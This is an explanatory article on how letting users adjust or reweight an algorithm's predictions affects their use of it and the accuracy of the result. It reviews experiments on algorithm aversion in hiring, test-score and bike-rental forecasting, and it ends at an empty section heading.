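# Letting Users Adjust an Algorithm's Output: Effects on Use and Accuracy

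## What does it mean to give users control over a decision aid?

A decision aid gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves some part of the decision to that person. Examples include a risk score that a judge reads before a bail hearing and a sales forecast that a retail planner consults before ordering stock. Many decision aids let the user move a prediction up or down, decide how much each piece of information counts, or set the recommendation aside. Designers add these features largely because people tend to reject algorithms that they cannot influence. However, features that lead people to use an algorithm more do not always lead to better decisions.

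### A hiring tool

Suppose a company has fifty applicants for five posts and wants to hire the people who will perform best. For each applicant, it has three pieces of information to base a prediction on, called predictors: an ability test score, a personality score and an interview rating, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome it wants to predict is job performance after a year, measured as a percentile among colleagues.

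A manager can combine the three numbers in her head. She reads the file, forms an impression and guesses that this applicant will end up around the 80th percentile. This is holistic prediction, and it has no fixed rule: she may lean on the interview for one applicant and on the test for the next. (Older work calls it "clinical" prediction, because the debate began among clinical psychologists.) Mechanical prediction combines the predictors by a fixed rule that works the same way in every case. The usual rule is a weighted sum, for example:

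prediction = 0.5 × ability + 0.2 × personality + 0.3 × interview

An applicant with scores of 70, 50 and 80 gets (0.5 × 70) + (0.2 × 50) + (0.3 × 80) = 69. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* that these multipliers, called weights, can come from a regression on the records of past employees, from published research or from an expert's opinion. The simplest choice is to make them all equal.

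Two measures of accuracy recur in this field. Predictive validity is the correlation between the predictions and what later happened, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The optimal weights are the ones that give the highest predictive validity in a given population. Mean absolute error is the average distance between predictions and outcomes. If the tool predicts scores of 69, 55 and 40 for three applicants, and they later score 60, 58 and 34, the errors are 9, 3 and 6 and the mean absolute error is 6 points. Adding 10 points to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the mean absolute error to 14. That increase is acceptable when a company only wants to pick the best five of fifty applicants, but not when a planner has to decide how many crates to order.

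### The kinds of control

In the hiring tool, control could take any of these forms:

- Output adjustment changes the algorithm's prediction for a single case. The manager sees 69 and types 75. The adjustment is bounded if the interface limits the size or number of changes, say to 5 points per applicant or to ten applicants out of the fifty. Without such limits she could type 20 or 95.
- An override replaces the recommendation with a different decision. The tool ranks an applicant ninth for five posts, and the manager hires him anyway.
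- With self-chosen weights, the manager sets the weights once, before she looks at anybody, and the rule applies them to all fifty. If she picks 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the applicant above gets 70 where the company's weights gave him 69.
- She might choose the inputs or the training algorithm. She could drop the personality score, write the interview questions herself, or pick the statistical method that learns the weights from past employees.
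- She might add private information, meaning relevant facts that she has and the algorithm lacks. Perhaps she knows that the applicant took the ability test with a fever.

A manager's private information can enter a prediction in two ways, which Neumann and colleagues call by the older terms "clinical synthesis" and "mechanical synthesis." In clinical synthesis, the manager looks at the file and the algorithm's prediction together and then makes the final prediction herself. In mechanical synthesis, she writes down her own rating first, and the formula includes it at a fixed weight, like a fourth test score. They class clinical synthesis as holistic prediction because a person combines the information in the last step, and mechanical synthesis as mechanical prediction because the formula does.

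The same test applies to the other kinds of control. When a manager chooses the weights, the prediction remains mechanical because the same weights apply to every applicant, even if they are poorly chosen. When a manager adjusts or overrides the output, the final prediction depends on the manager's judgment of each case. A tight bound on adjustments limits how much that judgment can worsen or improve the prediction.

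### The record of fixed rules

All this would matter little if people combined information as well as formulas do. They mostly don't. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome for workers or students. The formula never had information that the expert lacked, and in many cases the expert had more. The average predictive validities were:

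| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Combining information about applicants with a formula, rather than holistically, improves predictions of job performance by more than 50%. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that, in a moderately selective company, holistic combination loses about a quarter of the selection system's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires.

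The evidence for the gap is stronger for some outcomes than for others. A regression formula fits the sample it was built on better than it will fit a new one. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two outcomes, though it never reversed. The holistic figure in the last row of the table is based on only 161 students. However, the researchers lacked the data to correct for unreliable performance ratings or for companies observing only the people they hired. Both problems probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

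Kuncel and colleagues point to inconsistency to explain why experts predict less accurately than a formula given the same facts. Judges weight the same information differently from one person they assess to the next, and these departures from their usual policy seldom carry any insight. The most striking evidence is an old finding that a formula imitating a judge's average weighting tends to predict better than the judge does. Adjusting a decision aid's output is the same kind of departure, but choosing its weights is not, because the same weights then apply to every case. The exact weights also often matter less than one would expect.

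An earlier, broader review found a similar pattern, but with more ties. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarized 136 studies of predictions about health and human behavior, from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. A study counted as a win only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct predictions against 50%. The formula won in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the human judge won in 8. Those 8 studies had no field or type of expert in common, so they didn't indicate where human judgment might do better. The full report of this meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

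Grove and Meehl held that when a formula and a person are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper. But a tie also means that a firm could leave the decision to its managers without losing accuracy, so the review supports fixed rules less strongly in some settings than in others. It also provides no direct evidence about adjustment, because it compared people's judgments with formulas and did not test people correcting a formula's output.

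Practitioners often answer that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl rejected this answer because the two can conflict. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him, so one prediction has to prevail. Unlike an admission decision, a numerical prediction can fall between the formula's 69 and the manager's 80, and bounded adjustment relies on such intermediate values.

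### Why people resist them

Few practitioners rely on a formula alone. In a 1987 survey that Neumann and colleagues describe, 2.5% of 163 industrial and organizational psychologists used mechanical prediction to assess individuals. Another 41.8% looked at a formula's result and then made their own judgment, and the remaining 55.7% used only their judgment. The survey is old, and newer ones are scarce.

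Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, identified one cause of such aversion. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results, some watched a statistical model's predictions, some saw both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

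People who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though the model was clearly better. In the MBA task, its predictions correlated .53 with the outcomes, compared with .16 for the participants' predictions. In a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, the correlations were .92 and .69, and people's error was almost twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both the model's and the human's performance, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, they were still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and the term now means reluctance to use an algorithm that people know makes errors, even when it errs less than people do.

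Confidence explains much of the effect. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human forecaster's larger errors lowered confidence in that forecaster in only one. Unrealistic expectations may contribute. In one experiment, participants without any practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, had already argued that people resist selection aids because they believe job performance can be predicted almost perfectly. Such expectations can't fully explain the effect, though, because many of Dietvorst's participants bet on the human even though participants thought the model was more likely to get the exact answer.

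Participants in these experiments had to use the model's prediction unchanged or not at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey went on to test letting people adjust the prediction by a few points.

Aside from any concern about errors, people may dislike fixed rules because the rules leave them no real say in the decision. Researchers measure this sense of having a say as perceived autonomy. Nolan and Highhouse (2014), in *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices*, tested this explanation with two hypothetical hiring scenarios. The figures here come from a review by Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021), *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*. In the first scenario, 296 working Americans imagined hiring a successor for their old job. They saw much more autonomy in an unstructured interview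 than in a structured one, a difference of 1.79 standard deviations. They also saw more autonomy in combining the information by intuition than by formula, but that difference was only 0.32 standard deviations.

The second experiment, with 142 people, tested control within a standardized procedure. Participants who could choose the weights in the formula were more willing to use the procedure than those who got the organization's weights, and this difference explained about 7% of the variation in their answers. Choosing the interview questions and the attributes to assess had no effect of its own. Stated willingness was highest when participants could choose the weights freely but the questions were already fixed. The kind of control therefore mattered, and more control did not always increase willingness. However, participants were answering about an imaginary job, and people who say they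 would use a tool do not always use it.

Letting users quantify the information themselves may also help. Niessen, Kausel and Neumann found in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* that decision makers felt more autonomy and were more willing to use quantified information when they had quantified it themselves than when someone else had.

Designers have at least three reasons to offer users control. Two concern the user's attitude, since control may make errors easier to forgive and may satisfy a wish to have a say. The third is that users may know something the formula can't take into account, such as a fever that nobody recorded. Only data can show whether users reserve their changes for such cases.

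### Evidence that people like algorithms

The case for control would be weaker if people followed algorithms readily without it, and in some settings they do. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them a piece of advice, and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues then computed the "weight on advice", which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

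weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager predicts 80, the tool predicts 70 and she settles on 76, she has moved 4 of the 10 points toward the tool's prediction, so her weight on advice is 0.4. In the photograph task, the average weight was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an "algorithm" and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The weight was also higher for the algorithm in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and guesses about who would find whom attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction study, the researchers on average expected participants to give more weight to advice from other people.

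Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but gave participants no information about past performance. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another person, and by 66% when the alternative was their own judgment. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own opinion. Most people will still accept an algorithm before they have seen any errors, which is consistent with Dietvorst's experiments, where aversion set in after people had watched the model work.

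A control feature meant to overcome algorithm aversion is therefore probably more useful where users see results come in, as a retail planner does every week, than where the outcome is years away. Experience in the field may also matter. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice of any kind. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. Most workplace decision aids are for professionals, so laypeople's openness to algorithms is only limited reassurance.

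The algorithms in these experiments were simple. Dietvorst and colleagues used statistical models of past data, and Logg and colleagues mostly used averages of other people's guesses. None of the algorithms was a chatbot that could respond to participants' objections.

### What counts as an improvement

Claims that control "works" can refer to three results. The first is uptake, the share of people who choose to use the algorithm. The second is how far users depart from the algorithm's output once they have it. Researchers measure this by the adjustment rate (the share of cases in which users change the output), the size of the changes, or, when people form their own estimate first, the weight they place on the algorithm's advice. The third is the accuracy of the final decisions.

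None of these guarantees the others. The managers at the imaginary company could all adopt the tool and then rewrite every prediction. Uptake would be full, but accuracy might not improve. They could also follow the tool closely but still less than they should. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, and a participant who wanted to be accurate should have dropped his own guess entirely. Participants gave that advice an average weight of .34, more than the .24 that people gave to advice from one random stranger, so they appreciated the algorithm but still underused it.

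Judging accuracy also requires a comparison, which the hiring tool can illustrate with invented but plausible numbers. Managers on their own have a mean absolute error of 26 points. The fixed formula has an error of 20, but only 40% of managers agree to use it. If those who refuse predict as well as the others, the average error across the company is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 26 = 23.6. When the designers allow adjustments, uptake rises to 70%, but the adjustments make some predictions worse, and the error among users rises to 22. The company's average falls to 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 26 = 23.2.

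Whether the option to adjust the formula improves accuracy depends on the comparison. The adjustable tool's error is 2.8 points lower than that of people working alone, but 3.2 points higher than that of the fixed formula when everyone follows it. Compared with the fixed formula as these managers would actually use it, the adjustable tool reduces error by 0.4 points, and slightly worse adjustments would have eliminated that gain. An employer who can require the formula should use the second comparison, while the third is more appropriate where users are free to ignore it. Almost any tool looks good compared with people alone, since even a badly adjusted formula may beat unaided judgment, so a study that reports only this comparison cannot show that giving users control helped.

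## Do people use an algorithm more when they can adjust it?

In most experiments, people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its output, even slightly. When people choose between their own predictions and a model's, the option to change the model's predictions usually raises the share who choose the model by 20 to 25 percentage points. Letting people move each prediction by 2 points works about as well as letting them move it by 10. It is less clear whether the adjustments themselves improve accuracy, because much of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have ignored the model.

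### Predicting test scores

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions reduces algorithm aversion. In all three main experiments, participants predicted the percentile ranks of real American high school seniors on a standardized math test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favorite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students made its predictions from the same facts. Participants learned that these predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

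For the first experiment, 288 people came to a university laboratory and each made predictions for 20 students. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error, and they earned no bonus if their average error was above 25. A participant who matched the model's usual accuracy would earn $2.

People in three of the four groups had to choose once, before seeing any student, whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. In the first group, anyone who chose the model had to accept its predictions unchanged. In the second, they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and in the third, they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with any number they liked. The fourth group didn't have to choose. They saw the model's prediction for every student and could use it as much or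 as little as they wanted.

Only 32% of people who could not change the model's predictions chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half of the predictions. The people who could not make changes also made larger errors and earned less than each of the other groups. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to low use of the model rather than low skill, since people who turned the model down did much worse than people who used it.

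People who chose an adjustable model changed its predictions only moderately, by an average of 4.71 percentiles under the 10-percentile limit and 5.29 when they could overrule ten predictions. People in the fourth group, who could change the predictions without limit, moved 8.18 percentiles away from the model on average. They still stayed closer to it than the first group, whose members all made predictions without seeing the model's and differed from it by 18.66 percentiles. Nobody in the fourth group had an average error above 28 percentiles, so just seeing the model's number seems to have prevented the worst results.

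### How small the limit can be

A limit of 10 percentiles still allows people to make sizable corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the second experiment to find out whether people cared how much they could adjust. It involved 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The maximum bonus was now 50 cents, and the groups differed only in how far they could move each prediction.

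| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

Cutting the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 lowered uptake by 3 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The limit may still have an effect, because with about 208 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 6. The researchers acknowledge that limits of 1 or 20 percentiles might also give different results. But they also found that uptake changed little in another experiment, which varied how many predictions people could overrule.

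Suppose the changes people would like to make are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentiles. Under a limit of 10, they would average 5, as they did. If tighter limits merely cut off the larger changes, the average would be 3.75 under a limit of 5 and 1.8 under a limit of 2, but the actual averages were 2.61 and 1.33. People may have taken the limit as a hint about how large a reasonable change would be. If so, a tight limit would frustrate fewer of them than designers might expect. However, the averages come from different people, and nobody asked them what they would have done under another limit.

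Higher uptake also did not always bring predictions closer to the model's. In the group with the 10-percentile limit, predictions were, on average, about as far from the model's as in the group that could change nothing. More people used the model, but some who would probably have accepted its predictions unchanged now altered them. Predictions were clearly closer only with the limits of 5 and 2. Errors still fell in all three adjustable groups, probably because small departures from the model by many people add less error than large departures by a few.

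### After seeing the model's errors

Participants in the first two experiments chose whether to use the model before they had any experience with it, which is when people are most willing to accept one. In the third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten predictions, with feedback in between.

In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned how much participants could adjust the model's predictions, and nobody could opt out of using the model. Half of the participants had to use the predictions unchanged, a quarter could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, and the limit made no difference to their satisfaction. They were only slightly more confident that the process had performed well, and that difference could be due to chance.

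The first round is also the paper's clearest test of whether adjustment improves predictions, because everyone used the same model and the ability to change it was randomly assigned. People with the fixed model made smaller errors than people who could change it freely, and about the same errors as people who could change it by at most 10 percentiles. The differences were small, with an average bonus of 19 cents for the fixed model and 18 cents for free adjustment.

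Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, their own predictions alone, or the model with adjustments, which were limited for some participants and unlimited for others. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. Seeing errors therefore did not stop most people from using the model when they could adjust it.

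Being able to adjust the model also seems to have made people more willing to give up that control later. Of the participants who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% later chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those given the fixed version. Those who had been able to adjust it also thought more highly of the model's accuracy relative to their own. But people with the fixed model made no predictions in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own performance. As Dietvorst and colleagues note, this may have left them with a more favorable view of their own judgment, so some of the difference may not be due to control.

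The average errors in the second round were 17.90 percentiles for people who chose bounded adjustment, 18.20 for those who chose the model alone, 20.25 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.50 for those who relied on themselves. The difference between 17.90 and 18.20 is well within chance, so it is not evidence that bounded adjustment beats the model. People also picked these methods themselves, so some groups may have had more careful or more skilled participants than others.

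One second-round comparison was randomized. Some participants had bounded adjustment on their menu and others had free adjustment, and those with the bounded option made smaller errors and earned more. This is good evidence that designers who allow adjustment should limit it, at least when users have no information that the model lacks. It doesn't show whether designers should allow adjustment at all, because every second-round menu included some form of it.

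### A replication with bike rentals

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic design with a different task and kind of model. They recruited 280 participants online, who used the weather, the time of day and the type of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. Rentals averaged 190 an hour and ranged from 0 to 1,000. Participants learned that the model's average error was 80 bikes, and they could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions.

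About a third of the participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all. Another third could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes if they chose the model, and the rest saw every prediction and could change it freely. More people again chose the model when they could adjust it, with 73.9% choosing it under the 50-bike limit and 51.1% when they couldn't change its predictions.

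The researchers also asked whether an explanation could do the work of control. They used a model that adds up one separate curve for each piece of information:

prediction = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + … + f₆(time of day)

Each curve can be drawn, so a user can see, for example, how predicted demand changes as the temperature rises. Half of the participants saw these curves and half did not. Uptake was 63.9% with the curves and 60.2% without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average errors, in bikes per hour, were as follows:

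| | Saw the curves | Did not see them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Free changes | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

People who saw the curves made smaller errors in every row, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so we can't tell from their experiment whether transparency helps slightly or not at all. The transparency was also rather weak, since participants looked at general curves before they started and got no explanation of individual predictions.

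Both groups that could adjust the model's predictions did significantly better than the group that could not. The group that could adjust freely had the lowest average error. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding in favor of limits, because everyone in that group saw the model's predictions, whereas about a quarter of the people with the 50-bike limit had chosen to work without the model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the limit with the effect of seeing the predictions, and the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. All three groups had larger errors than the 80 bikes that participants could have expected from the model alone.

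Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that access helps people identify and correct the model's shortcomings. Access clearly helped, since almost nobody without it beat the model, but it is harder to tell whether people were correcting real shortcomings. About 40% of the 165 participants who could both see and change the predictions beat the model. If they had moved each prediction up or down by one bike at random, about half would have finished slightly ahead of the model by luck. A better test would be whether the same people beat the model again on a new set of hours.

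### Algorithms or advice in general?

In all these experiments, participants chose between a model and their own judgment, so the option to adjust might have made them more willing to use algorithms in particular or to rely on anyone else at all. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people. Half could choose to use a model's predictions and half could choose to use those of an earlier participant, and both sources had an average error of 17.5 percentiles. When people could move each prediction by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose the model rose from 46% to 69%. The share who chose the other person's predictions rose by almost as much, from 21% to 41%. The option to adjust therefore makes people more willing to commit to outside advice, whether it comes from a model or a person.

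In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) removed the option of relying on oneself. They gave the test-score task to 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, who chose between recommendations from a model and from another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate, and the researchers had picked recommendations that were almost always within 2 percentiles of each other. In one group, the chosen recommendation automatically became the participant's prediction. In the other group, participants could change the recommendation without limit.

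Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they could make no changes, so they showed no aversion to it. The option to adjust raised this share by 7 percentage points. This gain is much smaller than those in the other experiments, but it measures a different effect, the shift from a human adviser to a model when users can adjust either one.

The accuracy results are easier to interpret, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and everybody received a recommendation. Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not adjust. They were also more confident in their own estimates (48 out of 100, compared with 41), despite predicting slightly worse. Together with the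 first round of the third Dietvorst experiment, this makes two randomized comparisons in which unchanged recommendations were at least as accurate as adjusted ones.

Letting people adjust an algorithm has a fairly large effect on uptake compared with other remedies for algorithm aversion. The meta-analysis *Interaction Context is Key* pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on such remedies and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people and algorithms interact had the largest effect, at 0.55. When percentages are converted to this scale with a standard formula, the second Dietvorst experiment and the bike-rental replication both show effects of about 0.5. The first laboratory experiment shows an effect of about 1, which looks unusual.

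The effect of adjustability in the laboratory was unusually large, mainly because so few people accepted the fixed model. In the experiments where the alternative was one's own judgment, uptake was 68% to 76% for the adjustable model and 32% to 51% for the fixed one. An organization can therefore expect a smaller increase in use from adjustability if most of its staff would accept the fixed model anyway.

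### Control over how the model is built

Users can also influence a model before it makes any predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compares this "process control" with "outcome control", the power to change the predictions. Process control lets people choose which input factors the model uses or which algorithm learns from the data.

Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Giving people control over both the process and the outcome reduced aversion no more than either kind of control alone. Once people have one meaningful form of control, a second may add little, just as allowing larger adjustments adds little once people can make small ones.

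Cheng and Chouldechova's replication only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they draw attention to problems of reproducibility. They ran the studies on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another website for recruiting participants. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a shorter account of the same research, discusses the difficulty of replicating such experiments with online workers. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because two of the three main Dietvorst experiments and the bike-rental replication also relied on online workers. The successful replication in 2025 makes it unlikely that the basic effect is due to chance, but its size may well depend on who takes part.

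Other evidence also suggests that giving people a say over an algorithm's inputs does little to increase their reliance on it. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, asked 216 people in the United Kingdom to make medical diagnoses and predict the results of football matches. Participants gave a first answer, saw a model's advice and then gave a final answer. About half could choose whether an algorithm, a human expert or both had selected the model's inputs. Most preferred the combination, and the purely algorithmic selection was the least popular. Yet participants relied on the advice to the same extent whichever selection method was used, and being able to choose the method did not increase their reliance.

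This was a weaker form of control than picking the inputs oneself, but people's behavior didn't match their stated preferences, which is a reason for caution. Nolan and Highhouse's hiring scenarios showed a similar difference between choosing weights and choosing attributes. Perhaps people feel that they shape a prediction by deciding how to combine the information but not by choosing which information to include. None of these experiments tested this directly.

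According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), research on business forecasting indicates that forecasters who can choose the model or set its parameters may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. People do not always choose the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. If this holds up, a company could let forecasters choose between models instead of letting them change every prediction.

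### Why a little control is enough

The most natural explanation is that people hope to correct the model's errors. They know it will sometimes be badly wrong and expect to notice when it is. Dietvorst and colleagues designed their experiments with this idea in mind. It explains why people also find another person's predictions more attractive when they can adjust them, since they expect those to contain errors too.

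But if people used the algorithm mainly because they hoped to correct its errors, the size of the limit should matter a great deal. In the second experiment, a person with a 2-percentile limit who moved every prediction in the right direction could have reduced an average error of 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5, and either error earned 20 cents under the payment rule. A person with a 10-percentile limit could in principle have gained much more, but nearly the same share of people chose to use the algorithm. The hope of correcting errors could still play a part if people don't realize how little a small limit lets them correct.

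Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome rather than a lot of it. Consistent with this, people who could adjust the model's output within limits were as satisfied as people who could adjust it freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could not adjust it. But the experiments did not measure perceived autonomy, so the conclusion depends on people's choices and on the failure of the simplest alternative explanation.

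Choosing a model's inputs also gives people a say, but it did not reduce aversion, so a wish for some say does not explain everything either. People seem to want a particular kind of influence, or at least influence that they expect to make a difference. They also weigh control against results. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Schaap, who found that people prefer whichever method gives them the greatest yields or the most control, and predicts that they will increasingly choose algorithms as these improve.

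People also have a less psychological reason to prefer the adjustable model. They can leave every prediction alone, so in principle it offers everything the fixed model does and more. Someone undecided between the model and her own judgment may need only a slight push, and the option to make changes could provide it, since it has no apparent downside unless her changes later make the predictions worse. That would explain a sharp increase in use even if most people don't care much about control.

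Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, helps to explain how closely people followed the model's predictions once they had seen them. It can't explain the higher uptake in the first two Dietvorst experiments, because participants chose the model before seeing any of its predictions. People who saw the model's prediction first stayed within about 8 percentiles of it even when they were free to choose any number, while people who had not seen it were almost 19 percentiles away. An employer might therefore considerably increase how much staff rely on a model by showing them its prediction before they form their own, without asking them to commit to anything.

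### Outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, people decided once whether to use the model, at the start of a session that lasted less than half an hour. A retail planner faces a similar decision every week and can change her mind whenever the forecasts go wrong. The third Dietvorst experiment came closest to this, but it included only one round of feedback. The stakes were also low, with a maximum bonus of 50 cents, so keeping some control would cost a participant a few cents. She might be less willing to give up money for control if her own salary were at stake, or more willing if her reputation depended on the result.

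The people in these experiments had no information about the students or the weather beyond the model's inputs, but professionals often do. That information could make the option to adjust more attractive to professionals and their adjustments more accurate, so a tight limit might reduce both their satisfaction and their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that professional forecasters would be an especially informative group to study.

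The evidence on longer use is anecdotal. Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* describes schools that received a model's output as advice and could change as much of it as they liked. The schools were skeptical at first and made only some use of the model, but over time they came to follow it almost completely. This resembles the 30% of participants who gave up adjustment after trying it. But there was no comparison group, and the schools were working with researchers who believed in the model, so it's unclear whether the schools came to follow the model because they were free to change its output or because they became familiar with it.

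Many decisions also don't allow partial adjustment. A planner can change a forecast of 190 bikes to 200, but a person identifying an aircraft can only accept or reject the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point on such a task. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and the West Point group 44.4%. People still often reject good advice, and letting them adjust it within limits offers no obvious remedy when the answer is yes or no.

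Language models are a different case because users can usually edit an answer or ask for another one. Researchers have begun to measure how control over these systems affects people's attitudes. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 participants asked Google's Gemini chatbot about four health topics. Some could not customize the answers, for instance by making them shorter or longer, some could if they wished, and some had to. Customization increased participants' sense of control, and those who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied.

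That agrees with the satisfaction results for statistical models, but it provides little evidence about whether people use the advice. Participants changed the form of the advice rather than its substance, and a satisfied user may still not follow it. A study closer to the Dietvorst experiments would have people choose in advance between their own answers and a language model's, and would let only some of them edit the model's answers.

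## How do people's own weights differ from the best ones, and what does that cost?

People tend to rely too much on some weak predictors, especially unstructured interviews, and too little on ability tests. Moderately wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly as long as every predictor counts in the right direction, but putting most of the weight on the weakest predictor can lower a formula's predictive validity by about a third. Applying good weights inconsistently, as people do in holistic prediction, can lower it just as much. A decision aid that applies the user's own weights removes the inconsistency, leaving only the errors in the weights.

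### The accuracy of a weighted sum

A short formula gives the predictive validity of any weighted sum:

r = w′v ÷ √(w′Rw)

Here w is the list of weights, v is the list of validities (each predictor's own correlation with the outcome), and R is the table of correlations among the predictors. The top of the fraction multiplies each weight by its predictor's validity and adds up the results. The bottom is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. For two predictors that correlate r₁₂ with each other, the formula becomes:

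r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r₁₂)

The formula assumes standardized predictors, meaning each score is expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. With raw scores, a predictor that varies more has more influence at the same weight. If interview ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and ability scores have one of 5, a manager who gives both a weight of 0.5 in effect gives the interview four times the influence.

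If the hiring tool's ability test, personality score and interview have validities of .30, .20 and .10 and don't correlate with one another, the denominator of the fraction is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The optimal weights are then proportional to the validities.

| Weights (ability, personality, interview) | Calculation | Predictive validity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (3 : 2 : 1) | 1.40 ÷ √14 | .374 |
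| Equal (1 : 1 : 1) | 0.60 ÷ √3 | .346 |
| Mostly interview (20 : 20 : 60) | 0.16 ÷ √0.44 | .241 |

Equal weights lose only 7% of the achievable validity, even though they give the best predictor no more weight than the worst. The weights that favor the interview lose 36%. If the company hires the top tenth of a large group of applicants whose scores follow a normal distribution, the optimal weights will give it new employees who perform 0.66 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That advantage falls to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.42 with the interview-heavy weights.

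If each pair of predictors correlated .20, the three validities would fall to .333, .293 and .215 because the predictors would partly overlap. The optimal weights would also shift to 15:8:1, since the two tests would already contain most of what the interview could add. A manager who judges each predictor separately could easily miss this, even if she knows all three validities.

### Knowledge and consistency

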